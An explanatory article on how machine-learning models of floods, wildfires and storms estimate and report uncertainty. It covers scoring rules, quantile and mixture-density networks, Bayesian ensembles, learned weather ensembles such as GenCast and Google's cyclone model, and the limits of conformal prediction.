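# Uncertainty in machine-learning models of natural-hazard risk: how it is estimated, reported and ignored

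## What is a machine-learning risk product, and where does its uncertainty come from?

A machine-learning model of natural-hazard risk uses patterns in past data to estimate what a flood, storm or fire will do at a given place. Some are hazard models, which describe the event itself, such as the depth of the water or the speed of the wind. Others are damage models, which estimate the harm to a building or identify it in photographs taken afterwards. A risk product is a forecast, score, map or loss estimate made from a model's output and given to someone who has to make a decision.

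Weather forecasters use such products to issue warnings, and emergency managers use them to choose which streets to evacuate. Insurers use them to set premiums, banks to check the houses that secure their mortgages, home buyers to compare addresses, and aid agencies to look for the worst-hit districts after a disaster. Many commercial products combine machine learning with physical simulation and older statistical tables, so it matters which part of a product the machine learning supplies.

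### One house, from rain to money

Risk analysts divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. *A Risk Professional’s Guide to Physical Risk Assessments* (2025), a comparison by the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP) of 13 companies that sell risk estimates, defines hazard as the physical intensity of an event at a location. Exposure is whatever is in the event's path, and vulnerability is how easily it is harmed. Analysts combine the three to estimate the loss.

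*Property-Level Flood Risk Assessment Using AI-Enabled Street-View Lowest Floor Elevation Extraction* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2026) follows this chain for houses in 18 areas of Texas. Some rain soaks into the ground, and the rest runs into streets and rivers. A hydraulic simulation calculates how high the water will stand on each patch of land. The team took these heights for the 100-year flood from Fathom, a flood-modelling company. The 100 years is a return period, which is one divided by the yearly probability of a flood larger than a given size. A flood larger than the 100-year flood therefore has a 1% chance of happening each year, even the year after such a flood, and about a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

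The depth of water inside the house is the height of the flood minus the elevation of the lowest floor. A table from the US Army Corps of Engineers converts that depth into a damage ratio, which is the cost of repair divided by the value of the house. The ratio is 13.4% when the water just reaches the floor, 23.3% at one foot and 32.1% at two feet. Multiplying the ratio by the value of the house gives the cost of repair in dollars.

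A $300,000 house with one foot (0.30 m) of water inside has an estimated loss of $69,900. If the floor height is wrong by 0.19 m, the average error in earlier tests of the image method that the Texas team used, the true depth could be 0.11 m or 0.49 m, and the loss about $51,000 or $86,000. Errors in floor height matter more when the water is near floor level. Li and colleagues apply the table only where water stands above the floor, so the estimated loss jumps from zero to $40,200 as the water rises from just below the floorboards to just above them.

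### Where the learned parts sit

In the Texas study, machine learning supplies only the floor height. Image-recognition software finds the front door and the road in Google Street View pictures, and geometry does the rest. This worked for 49.0% of the 12,241 houses. To fill the gaps, the team trained models built from decision trees on terrain, location and flood exposure. In cross-validation, which tests a model on houses held back from its training, the models explained anywhere from 16% to 97% of the variation in floor height, depending on the area. In five areas the results were so poor that the team made no predictions at all. (One of the listed predictors is a water depth calculated from the floor height itself, so the better scores may flatter the models.)

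In other products, the learned model forecasts the hazard. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tests three learned weather models on 178 tropical cyclones. A learned model can also imitate a slow simulation, and modellers then call it a surrogate or emulator. Mercier, Lapeyre and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Operational GNN-Based Multimesh Surrogate for Fast Flood Forecasting*, built one for the River Têt in France. It produces a six-hour forecast in about 0.4 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with about 180 minutes on 56 processor cores for the physical simulation. The team judged the surrogate by how well it reproduced the simulation, which does not show whether the simulation matches the river. *Observation-Guided Neural Surrogate Learning for Scientific Simulation Emulation* (2026) makes this distinction when it describes its contribution as emulation "rather than independent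 validation of real-world flood depth".

Some models predict loss directly. *From Explaining to Enabling* (2026) uses claims from the US federal flood insurance programme to fit a model of damage divided by insured value, and *DELUGE* (2026) combines insurance records with a national inventory of buildings. Other models assess damage from images after the event. *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi view Ground level Imagery* (2025) applies models that process both images and text to ground-level photographs.

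### What can be wrong at each step

The $300,000 house collects uncertainty all the way along the chain:

- **Rain.** A forecast of tomorrow's storm starts from imperfect measurements. An estimate for 2050 also depends on future emissions, and therefore on a scenario. Even naming the scenario does not settle the matter: GARP asked its vendors about a single high-emissions scenario, and the warming they assumed by 2100 ranged from 3.2°C to 5.7°C.
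- **Water depth.** Simulations contain parameters, such as the roughness of a river bed, that modellers have to estimate. The structure of the model may be wrong too. If the equations or the neural network leave out a process (blocked drains, say), better parameters will not put it back.
- **Location.** Fathom's flood map in the Texas study has cells 30 metres wide. An address error larger than that can give a house its neighbour's flood. One of GARP's vendors placed a Boston shop on a similarly named road in Atlanta.
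- **Building.** Floor height, basement and construction material all change the damage, and often nobody has recorded them.
- **Damage ratio.** The Army Corps table rests on claims from the Gulf Coast, mostly for single-storey houses on concrete slabs. Li and colleagues doubt that it suits mobile homes or houses on piers.
- **Money.** The tax assessor's valuation stands in for the cost of replacing the house.

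These errors compound, and it is hard to trace a doubtful loss figure back to its main cause. In *Uncertainty in climate risk*, Pianosi (2026) describes this as still very complex and sees cultural as well as technical barriers to doing it properly.

Analysts cannot assign a probability to every item on the list. Thompson and Warmink (2017), in *Natural Hazard Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis*, classify uncertainties by how much analysts can say about them. Analysts can estimate the probability that lightning will start a fire. They can describe possible paths for future emissions, but not how likely each path is. Thompson and Warmink think too little is known about ash's role in starting debris flows after a fire even to list the possibilities. A percentage reported with a risk product therefore covers only the uncertainties that analysts have quantified.

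### The vocabulary of stated uncertainty

NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, gives an example of a forecast that includes its uncertainty: an 80% chance that a river will exceed 15 feet, a 30% chance that it will exceed 18 feet and a 10% chance that it will exceed 20 feet. These are points on a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities a model assigns to all possible outcomes instead of giving one best estimate. The chance of a level between 15 and 20 feet is 80% minus 10%, or 70%, so that range is a 70% prediction interval.

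Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. If only 50 of the next 100 floods fall inside their 70% intervals, coverage is 50% and the forecasts are overconfident. Calibration, a more general idea, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, events forecast at 30% should happen in 30% of similar situations (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*).

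A forecast can be calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30% of April days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every April morning will be perfectly calibrated in the long run, but won't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Such forecasts lack sharpness, which is the narrowness of the predictive distribution. A river-level forecast of 17 to 18 feet is sharper than one of 15 to 20 feet, whatever level the river reaches. Forecasters want as much sharpness as they can get without losing calibration.

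### Chance, ignorance and rare events

Aleatory uncertainty is the variability that would remain even if the model were perfect. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as too little data or the wrong model. In *Uncertainties in natural systems may be uncomfortable, but ignoring them would be absurd* (2026), Marzocchi, Montanari and a task force from the Italian research project RETURN illustrate both with the Kamp River in Austria. They fit four standard statistical curves to the river's highest flow in each year from 1951 to 2021. Each curve describes the aleatory uncertainty, which is how much the yearly peak varies by chance. The differences between the curves are epistemic, because the record doesn't show which curve is right. The task force wants to estimate a 500-year flood, a flow with a yearly probability of 0.002, from only 71 years of measurements.

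The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model. If a model's only input is the month, tomorrow's rain is largely a matter of chance. Adding this morning's satellite image shows that some of that apparent chance was ignorance. Marzocchi and Montanari therefore treat the distinction as meaningful only relative to a model.

Epistemic uncertainty is large for rare events because records contain few of them. Pedram Hassanzadeh, a University of Chicago researcher quoted in Smart Cities Dive (2026), says AI weather models typically draw on about 40 years of history. At any one place, the chance that 40 years contain no 100-year flood is about 67%. Pooling data from many places helps, but the most violent events are still scarce.

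Researchers still disagree about how a learned model behaves on events unlike those in its training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed every Category 3 to 5 cyclone from a model's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest class. The model could not forecast them accurately, though it showed promise when strong storms from another region stayed in the data.

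Wessel and colleagues found more encouraging results for heat when they compared two learned weather models with the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF. An ensemble is a set of model runs whose spread represents the uncertainty. Of the local heat records of 2022, 39–45% were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the learned models. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to a similar level, but the ensemble still scored worse overall on extremes.

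The two results may not conflict. A record in the heat study is the highest temperature for one grid cell, month and hour, so a model's training data may well have included similar heat somewhere else, whereas Sun and colleagues removed all strong cyclones, anywhere on Earth, from theirs. One year of heat records is also weak evidence about floods or fires, and *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) still treats as unsettled whether a model that learns from data can generate a storm worse than any in its training data.

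### One probability or several

The Italian task force's main complaint is that natural-hazard research has no common hierarchy of uncertainties. Specialists in floods, earthquakes and climate have each invented their own terms (shallow and deep, internal and external, likelihood and confidence) for much the same problems. Thompson and Warmink noted the lack of a shared vocabulary nine years earlier, in 2017.

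The disagreement goes beyond words, as a comparison with another proposal shows. Wani, Majszak and colleagues (2025), in *On the safe side*, an opinion piece in the journal *PLOS Water*, recommend a predictive distribution that takes in every source of uncertainty at once. In simplified form:

P(outcome | data) = Σ P(outcome | model, parameters, inputs) × P(parameters | model, data) × P(model | data) × P(inputs)

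The bar means "given", and the sum runs over all combinations of model, parameters and inputs. The formula averages the predictions from every plausible version of the model, weighting each by how plausible that version is. If two equally credible models estimate the chance of a flood at 5% and 25%, the formula gives 15%. It also gives 15% if the estimates are 14% and 16%, so the average doesn't show how much the models disagree.

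Marzocchi and Montanari object to this loss because 15% alone does not show whether the models agree or whether the figure is an average of widely different assessments. They would keep the probabilities separate and report their distribution, using a single curve only where the spread is small. For a one-off choice with known costs, the blended 15% may be all a decision-maker needs. The spread matters to someone deciding whether to pay for more data or how much safety margin to build in. Designers of nuclear plants, the task force notes, usually work from the high end of the range. However, the spread in the task force's method depends on which models the experts included, and four curves fitted to the same 71 years of data can all be wrong together.

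Both camps agree that a single best estimate is worse than either approach. Wani and colleagues argue that people who especially fear a ruinous loss can act on that fear only if they know the loss is possible. They show two methods of mapping floodwater, and the one that gives a single answer misses an entire flooded channel. In its summary of the piece, NYU Tandon goes further and states that many current assessments "only give one answer".

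Neither text counts the products that omit uncertainty, so it is hard to say how many there are. *Flood Risk Follows Valleys, Not Grids* (2026), a study of flash floods in the Indian state of Himachal Pradesh, lists "point-estimate risk maps with no uncertainty" among the failings of earlier work. Of GARP's 13 vendors, nine give customers some measure of uncertainty and four give none. Most weather services already forecast with probabilities, so the complaint applies more to maps and loss estimates than to weather forecasts. Modellers have ways to get a range from a learned model.

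### Misuse

Misuse means using an output for a decision, or at a scale, that its accuracy does not support, whether in good faith or to suit an interest. This could easily happen with the Texas study. In one coastal neighbourhood, Li and colleagues report a median loss of $97,511 among the damaged houses and a largest single loss of $692,972, but they warn that their damage estimates are "order-of-magnitude regional screening values rather than precise property-level predictions". Marzocchi and Montanari observe that the public often mistakes detail for precision, and reporting losses to the last dollar encourages that mistake.

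A county could use these estimates to pick neighbourhoods for a closer survey without going against the warning. An insurer that used them to set one family's premium would be going against it, and so would a website that turned them into a risk score for a single home. The distinction is not always so clear, even to the people who build the models. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that insurers could use the floor heights to refine the risk classes of policyholders who have no surveyed elevation.

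## How does a learned hazard model produce a range instead of a single number?

To train a model, a modeller shows it past cases, measures how far its predictions were from what happened, and adjusts its internal numbers (the weights, in a neural network) to reduce the error. The formula for measuring the error is called the loss function. Whether the model gives a single number or a range depends largely on which loss function the modeller picks.

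### Why squared error gives only an average

Models are usually trained to minimize the squared error, (y − z)², where z is the prediction and y is the outcome. Suppose the records for a river contain ten storms that look identical in the model's inputs. After eight of them the river rose to 10 feet, and after the other two it rose to 20 feet. The model has to make the same prediction for all ten. Predicting 10 feet gives an average squared error of 20, and predicting 20 feet gives 80. The lowest possible average, 16, comes from predicting 12 feet, even though the river did not peak at 12 feet after any of the storms.

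This happens with any set of outcomes, because the average squared error splits into two parts:

average of (y − z)² = variance of y + (mean of y − z)²

The model can reduce only the second part, which it does by predicting the mean. The first part describes how much the outcomes vary. Users would want to know this, but training on squared error doesn't reward the model for reporting it.

The averaging blurs weather maps. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) examined forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in 2019, from GraphCast, an earlier Google model trained to minimise squared error. GraphCast's humidity map was smoother than the real atmosphere one day ahead and much smoother 15 days ahead. GraphCast also underestimated wind speeds. If a storm may pass on either side of a town, half the possible futures might have a 30 m/s wind from the east and half a 30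 m/s wind from the west, which average to zero.

### Penalties for a whole distribution

A scoring rule is a penalty applied to a predictive distribution instead of a single prediction. The rule is proper if forecasters can expect their lowest penalty when they state the probabilities they actually believe. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, credit much of the progress in the field to using proper scoring rules as loss functions.

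The pinball loss deals with one point of the distribution at a time. The 95th percentile, for example, is the level that the river stays below 95% of the time. For a percentile written as a fraction α, the loss is:

α × (y − z) if the outcome y is above the prediction z
(1 − α) × (z − y) if the outcome is below it

With α = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for a prediction a foot too low and 0.05 for one a foot too high. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the average loss as long as the river ends up above it more than 5% of the time, so the average loss is lowest at the 95th percentile. With α = 0.5, both errors give the same loss, and the model learns to predict the median.

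The logarithmic score evaluates a forecast of the whole distribution. It is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened. If an event occurs, the penalty is 1.6 for a forecast that gave it a 20% chance, 4.6 for one that gave it 1%, and infinite for one that gave it zero. Training on this score strongly discourages forecasts that rule out disasters, but it also means that a few events given very low probabilities can dominate the training.

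The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is gentler:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the outcome will be x or lower, and 1[x ≥ y] is 0 below the actual outcome and 1 from there upwards. For an ensemble of N members, the integral equals the average distance from the members to the outcome, minus half the average distance between members:

CRPS = (1/N) Σ |xₙ − y| − (1/2N²) Σ Σ |xₙ − xₘ|

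When a forecast is a single number the second term disappears and the CRPS is simply the absolute error. For the river that reaches 10 feet after 80% of storms and 20 feet after the rest, four possible forecasts score as follows, in feet:

| Forecast | Score if the river reaches 10 ft | Score if it reaches 20 ft | Average over the ten storms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 ft | 2.0 | 8.0 | 3.2 |
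| 10 ft | 0.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 ft (50%) or 20 ft (50%) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 ft (80%) or 20 ft (20%) | 0.4 | 6.4 | 1.6 |

The true probabilities have the lowest average score, and the squared-error answer of 12 feet has the highest. But after each of the eight ordinary storms, the flat forecast of 10 feet scored better than the true probabilities did. It takes many cases to show that reporting the true probabilities scores better on average, and rare floods provide few.

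### River flow: percentiles and densities

*QDeepGR4J* (Kapoor and Chandra, 2025) uses quantile regression, with the pinball loss, to forecast the flow of Australian rivers up to three days ahead. It starts from GR4J, a simple hydrological model that treats a river basin as two stores of water, one in the soil and one on its way to the river. Kapoor and Chandra keep the soil store and replace the rest of the model with a neural network, which takes seven days of weather data and the calculated state of the soil as input. They train the network three times, for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of flow, and the 5th and 95th bound a 90% prediction interval.

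Each interval's score is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the observed flow fell outside it, so lower is better. The tests covered five basins in each of seven states and territories, all in places where a large share of the rain runs off. The best version combines a soil store with an LSTM, a type of network with a memory for sequences. On years held back from training, it scored better than the same network without the soil store everywhere except Queensland. There it scored 12.1 against 11.9 on the held-back years, after scoring 8.1 against 12.1 on the training years. Doing so much worse on held-back years than on training years usually means that a network has partly memorised its training data, and such a network's intervals tend to be too narrow for new floods.

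Kapoor and Chandra also turn the percentiles into a flood alert. The risk is "high" if even the 5th percentile exceeds the flood threshold, "moderate" if the median does and "low" if only the 95th percentile does. At six stations in Queensland, they counted how many floods set off an alert of any level. With the threshold set at the 3-year flood, the hybrid caught at least 75% of floods at every station. At the 10-year level, it caught all of them at one station, 60% at another and none at three, and the sixth station has no result. The network without the soil store caught no floods at the 5-year level or above. The counts don't include false alarms, which Kapoor and Chandra expect because the upper percentile is sometimes far too high.

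Quantile regression takes little computation, with one training run per percentile. However, separately trained networks can produce inconsistent estimates, such as a 95th percentile below the median, and the 95th percentile does not measure how bad the worst 5% of cases could be. The intervals also cover only aleatory uncertainty and, as Kapoor and Chandra acknowledge, omit uncertainty about the network itself.

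A network can instead output a complete density. In the simplest version it gives the centre and width of a bell curve and learns both by minimising the logarithmic score. A single bell curve would suit the two-level river badly, since its peak would be at 12 feet. A mixture-density network outputs several curves and a weight for each:

p(y) = w₁ N(y; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂ N(y; μ₂, σ₂) + …

N is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, the weights w add up to 1, and the network recalculates all of these numbers for every new storm. Two narrow curves, with 80% of the weight at 10 feet and 20% at 20 feet, would describe the river well. Klotz and co-authors used mixture-density networks and a sampling method called dropout in a 2022 benchmark for uncertainty in hydrological prediction, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues,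 2025).

A density network needs only one training run and gives a probability for every level, including levels above any on record. At those levels, the probabilities depend mostly on the shape of the chosen curve, because there are few or no floods to correct it. The network also gives a width for a storm unlike any in its training data, but nothing in the training ensures that this width is large enough.

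### Wildfire danger: doubt about the network itself

Many different settings of a network's weights fit past data about equally well, and ordinary training keeps just one. Their predictions mostly agree where data are plentiful but can diverge far from the data, and modellers use the size of the disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights:

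P(weights | data) ∝ P(data | weights) × P(weights)

The model then averages the predictions from all plausible weights. Wani and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging for flood models. Calculating the average exactly is infeasible for a large network, so Kondylatos and colleagues compare three approximations.

The first, Bayes by Backprop, learns a centre and a width for every weight instead of a single value. To forecast a range, the modeller draws many random sets of weights and runs the network with each. The method roughly doubles the number of quantities to learn and slows both training and forecasting.

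Dropout sampling produces a range without extra training. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, and was introduced to stop the network memorising its training data. If the modeller leaves it on after training and runs the same input many times, the answers vary, and their spread gives the range. That spread depends partly on how many units the modeller chose to switch off.

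To build a deep ensemble, the modeller trains the whole network several times from different random starting weights and compares the results. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Like the four curves for the Kamp River, the networks share the same data and can all be wrong together.

To cover aleatory uncertainty as well, the team has the network output a centre and a width for the score that it converts into a probability of fire. For each set of weights, they then draw random noise of that width many times. The variance of all the resulting probabilities splits exactly in two:

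total = variance between the averages for each set of weights (epistemic) + average variance within each set (aleatory)

If three sets of weights give average fire probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, the uncertainty is largely epistemic. If all three average 50% but the noise moves each set's predictions between 20% and 80%, the uncertainty is aleatory.

The data cover the Mediterranean from 2006 to 2022 in one-kilometre squares, with 25,722 fires. For every fire, the team sampled two cases without a fire, at least 62 km from any known ignition. The network, again an LSTM, takes 45 days of weather, vegetation and soil moisture for a square, along with fixed features such as slope and distance to roads, and predicts whether a fire will start the next day. The team trained it on data up to 2019 and tested it on 2021 and 2022. In the results below, every model except the plain network includes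 the aleatory part. F1 balances missed fires against false alarms, and the calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The last column is the probability that a wrong prediction had higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | F1 | Calibration error | Errors ranked as more uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain network | 0.762 | 0.031 | none given |
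| Aleatory part only | 0.770 | 0.022 | 0.658 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.771 | 0.016 | 0.716 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.777 | 0.022 | 0.785 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.785 | 0.010 | 0.809 |

The gain in F1 is small. Bayes by Backprop found 82.0% of the fires, compared with 74.1% for the plain network, but it also raised more false alarms. The improvement in the last column matters more, because a user can set doubtful forecasts aside for a closer look. Without the most uncertain 20% of cases, F1 rises to about 0.85. But the networks' forecasts are more uncertain for fires than for quiet days, so an agency that ignored uncertain forecasts would discard a disproportionate number of real fires. Kondylatos and colleagues warn about missed detections, citing a fire near Madrid in July 2022 for which the predicted danger was fairly low and the uncertainty high.

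The separation of aleatory from epistemic uncertainty is less convincing. With Bayes by Backprop, the two rise and fall almost together across the test cases, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Among the most uncertain quarter of cases the correlation reverses to −0.56, which the team takes as evidence that the two contain different information when a case is difficult. Some of the reversal probably comes from how the cases were selected. If they were chosen because their two uncertainties had a large sum, those with less of one will tend to have more of the other. Better evidence for the separation is that aleatory uncertainty grew steadily as the forecast lengthened from one day to ten, while epistemic uncertainty stayed level. That is roughly what one would expect from ten separate models, each with plenty of data for its own forecast length.

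A bigger problem with reading the output as the probability of a fire is that a third of the cases in the sample are fires, whereas the full data has about one fire for every two million non-fires. If the sample differed from reality only in that ratio, an output of 50% would correspond to a real chance of about one in a million for that square on that day. The calibration errors in the table are measured against the sample's artificial mix.

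### Weather: many possible futures

The river and wildfire models treat each place separately, but some decisions depend on the chance that several places are hit at once. When two neighbouring towns each have a 20% chance of flooding, the chance that both flood is 4% if the floods are independent and 20% if they always happen together. An emergency manager with only one rescue team needs to know this joint chance. Weather forecasters estimate it by running an ensemble of complete forecasts and counting the members in which both towns flood.

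The traditional way to make an ensemble is to run a physical simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions. Price and colleagues tried this with GraphCast. The resulting ensemble was consistently overconfident and had a better continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in only 27% of comparisons. Varying the starting conditions produces too little spread if the model then smooths its forecasts towards an average.

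Their own model, GenCast, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It takes the two most recent states of the global atmosphere, 12 hours apart, and a map of random noise. A neural network gradually removes the noise until a plausible change in the weather remains. Adding that change to the current state gives a forecast for 12 hours ahead. GenCast then uses the new state as input, with fresh noise, and reaches 15 days after 30 rounds. Starting again with different noise produces a different possible forecast. The network learns from squared errors, but each correction is only a small step towards an average, and the noise determines which of the many possible maps it produces.

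Price and colleagues trained GenCast on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2018 and tested it on 2019. GenCast had a better CRPS than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length. The spread of its members was usually about as large as the error of their average, as it should be in a calibrated ensemble. One 15-day forecast took about eight minutes on one Google AI chip. The model still depends on a conventional weather centre for its starting conditions.

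*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster and simpler successor, FGN (functional generative network). FGN generates each six-hour step in a single pass, without gradual denoising, and makes a 15-day forecast in just under a minute. It represents epistemic uncertainty with a deep ensemble of four networks. To represent aleatory uncertainty, each network receives 32 random numbers at every step, which slightly alter its calculations in every layer. A 56-member ensemble consists of 14 forecasts from each network.

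The team trains FGN directly on the CRPS. From the same past weather the network makes two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and its penalty at each point on the map is:

½ (|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½ |x₁ − x₂|

This is a version of the CRPS with a correction for small ensembles. With two members, the score is zero if the outcome lies between the forecasts; otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer forecast. The network can't minimise this score simply by pushing the two forecasts ever further apart, because both are random draws from the same distribution. If that distribution is very wide, both draws will often land on the same side of the outcome and far from it.

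This penalty doesn't compare one place with another, so a separate model for each town could score perfectly and still get the chance of two towns flooding together wrong. Yet FGN's CRPS was better than GenCast's for regional averages and regional maximums, as well as for single points (by an average of 6.5%). Alet and colleagues speculate that this is because the same 32 numbers have to produce all the variation in about 87 million outputs, and the easiest way to do that may be to learn how the weather in different places varies together. The constraint may also be slightly too tight, since faint honeycomb patterns appear in some of the forecast maps.

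Each of the four networks took about 490 chip-days to train. One produced unstable forecasts during development, and the team had to replace it.

Training with a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibration. The learned climate model in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) has a spread within 4% of its error from the third day onwards, but its ensemble is too narrow if either an extra term in the loss or a restriction in the network's design is removed. Modellers can also adjust the ranges of a finished model, for instance with conformal methods, which use its errors on held-back cases.

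### Google's cyclone forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Google built a cyclone model on the FGN design and trained it on global weather and nearly 5,000 historical storms. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that, for storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model ran live in the 2025 hurricane season with 50 ensemble members, and Google raised the number to 1,000 for 2026.

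Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) presents track-error figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC). Up to 6 September 2026, Google's model had the lowest average track error of any publicly available model across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the NHC's official ones. In 2025, it had also beaten the official track forecast at most forecast lengths. It still led on tracks in mid-October, according to *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026). On intensity it only matched the official forecast, and a blend of several models did better than both.

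In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, an interview from after the 2025 season, Hogsett said that the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. Franklin's figures contradict him on track error, but he has a better case on consistency. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, Google's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its forecasts swung back and forth between runs, and Franklin thought that the NHC had settled on the right track sooner. The two forecasts aren't independent, because NHC forecasters consult Google's model when they prepare the official forecast. The 2026 results also depend heavily on Pacific storms, since NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) counts only ten named storms in the Atlantic, one of them a hurricane.

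None of this shows whether the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Franklin's charts score one track per forecast, from a version that the NHC has post-processed, as Hugging Face's *WeatherNext Cyclones* explains. A model can have the smallest average error and still produce too narrow a range of possible tracks.

Lowry does give one result for whole ensembles. HurriLab, a company that Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC, scored forecasts of Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October 2026, with the fair energy score, which is related to the CRPS but uses distances on a map. Google's ensembles scored best, followed by the learned ensembles of ECMWF and the US weather service, with the physics-based ensembles well behind. But the score combines accuracy and spread, so very accurate tracks can make up for a range that is somewhat too narrow, and a preliminary analysis of one storm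 cannot test calibration. Franklin and Hogsett are also both co-authors of Google's paper on the model, so their comparisons aren't independent, though they may well be fair.

Direct checks of the spread give less favorable results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that FGN gave better location probabilities than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but that its winds were too weak and its forecasts had calibration errors. Google's own evaluation of its newer model, *WeatherNext 3* (2026), finds that the model's range of storm intensities is generally too narrow. It also finds that the model is generally more overconfident than WeatherNext 2 about the extent of 34-knot and 50-knot winds.

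A larger ensemble is more likely to include rare scenarios. If a disastrous scenario has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 will miss it completely about 60% of the time, while an ensemble of 1,000 will contain about ten examples. These figures hold only if the model generates the scenario as often as it should. If the model's range of intensities is too narrow, counting the most violent storms among 1,000 members will give a steadier estimate of their probability, but the estimate will probably still be too low.

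## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and when does the guarantee fail?

Conformal prediction can widen prediction intervals that are too narrow without retraining the model, using the model's errors on cases it never trained on. It works with any model, whether a neural network or a physical simulation, and needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed. It mathematically guarantees that the intervals will contain the true value at a chosen rate, but only on average across all cases, so they can still miss the true value in most floods.

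### A margin from 19 errors

Suppose a model predicts how high a river will peak after a storm. The modeller trains it on some past storms and holds out 19 others. For each of the 19, the modeller measures the error, which is the distance between the predicted and actual peaks. For 90% coverage, the modeller takes the 18th smallest error and adds it to and subtracts it from each new prediction. If that error is 1.5 feet and the model predicts a peak of 12 feet for the next storm, the interval runs from 10.5 to 13.5 feet.

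The new storm will bring the number of errors to 20. If nothing sets it apart from the other 19 storms, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The interval contains the actual peak if the new error ranks 18th or lower, and the chance of that is 18/20, or 90%. With n held-out cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the margin is the error with rank:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

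Statisticians call this procedure split conformal prediction, and its guarantee is:

P(the outcome falls inside the interval) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires the new case and the held-out cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. This holds for independent storms under constant conditions, but not when the held-out storms came before a dam was built and the new storm comes after.

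In this example, every interval is three feet wide, whether for a drizzle or a hurricane. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) describes a popular variant that starts from the upper and lower percentiles of a quantile regression. The error is then how far the outcome falls outside those percentiles (negative if it falls inside), and the margin moves both ends of the range outwards or inwards. The intervals can then differ in width, but those differences come entirely from the underlying model.

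### An average over storms and valleys

The 90% is partly an average over all the sets of storms that the modeller might have held out. A modeller who happens to hold out 19 easy storms gets too small a margin and cannot tell. A formula in Pasche and colleagues' paper implies that about one in 12 modellers who hold out 19 storms would get a true coverage below 80%. With 999 storms, the true coverage would nearly always be between 88% and 92%.

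The guarantee is also an average over new cases. Suppose 90% of storms hit gentle valleys, where the intervals contain 97% of peaks, and 10% hit steep valleys, where they contain 27%. Overall coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but the interval for a town in a steep valley usually misses the peak. No method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without further assumptions. Modellers can calibrate separately for a few groups chosen in advance, such as steep and gentle valleys, but each group then needs enough held-out cases of its own.

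That doesn't help with severe events, because nobody can group storms by outcome before they happen. If a river floods on 5% of days, a 90% interval could miss every flood and still exceed its coverage target.

### When conditions change

Fenster, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to estimate how much water the snow held at 323 stations in the western United States (*Gaussian Process Decorrelation for Spatiotemporal Deep Learning-Based Snow Water Equivalent Prediction*). They set the prediction intervals using the model's errors from the winters of 2014 and 2015, then tested them on 2016 to 2019. The intervals were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, but did so 85.89% of the time. Coverage on individual days of the season ranged from 76.55% to 92.95%.

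Each day of the season had its own margin, calculated from 646 errors (323 stations in two winters). If both winters were unusually easy to predict, the margins would be too narrow for a typical winter, however many stations were added. Fenster and colleagues suggest differences between winters as one possible cause of the shortfall. Another possible cause is that they pooled stations with very different errors. At Copper Camp in Montana, the model predicted far too much snow in most of the test years. The margin sets only the width of the interval, which was centred on that prediction and so was too high as well.

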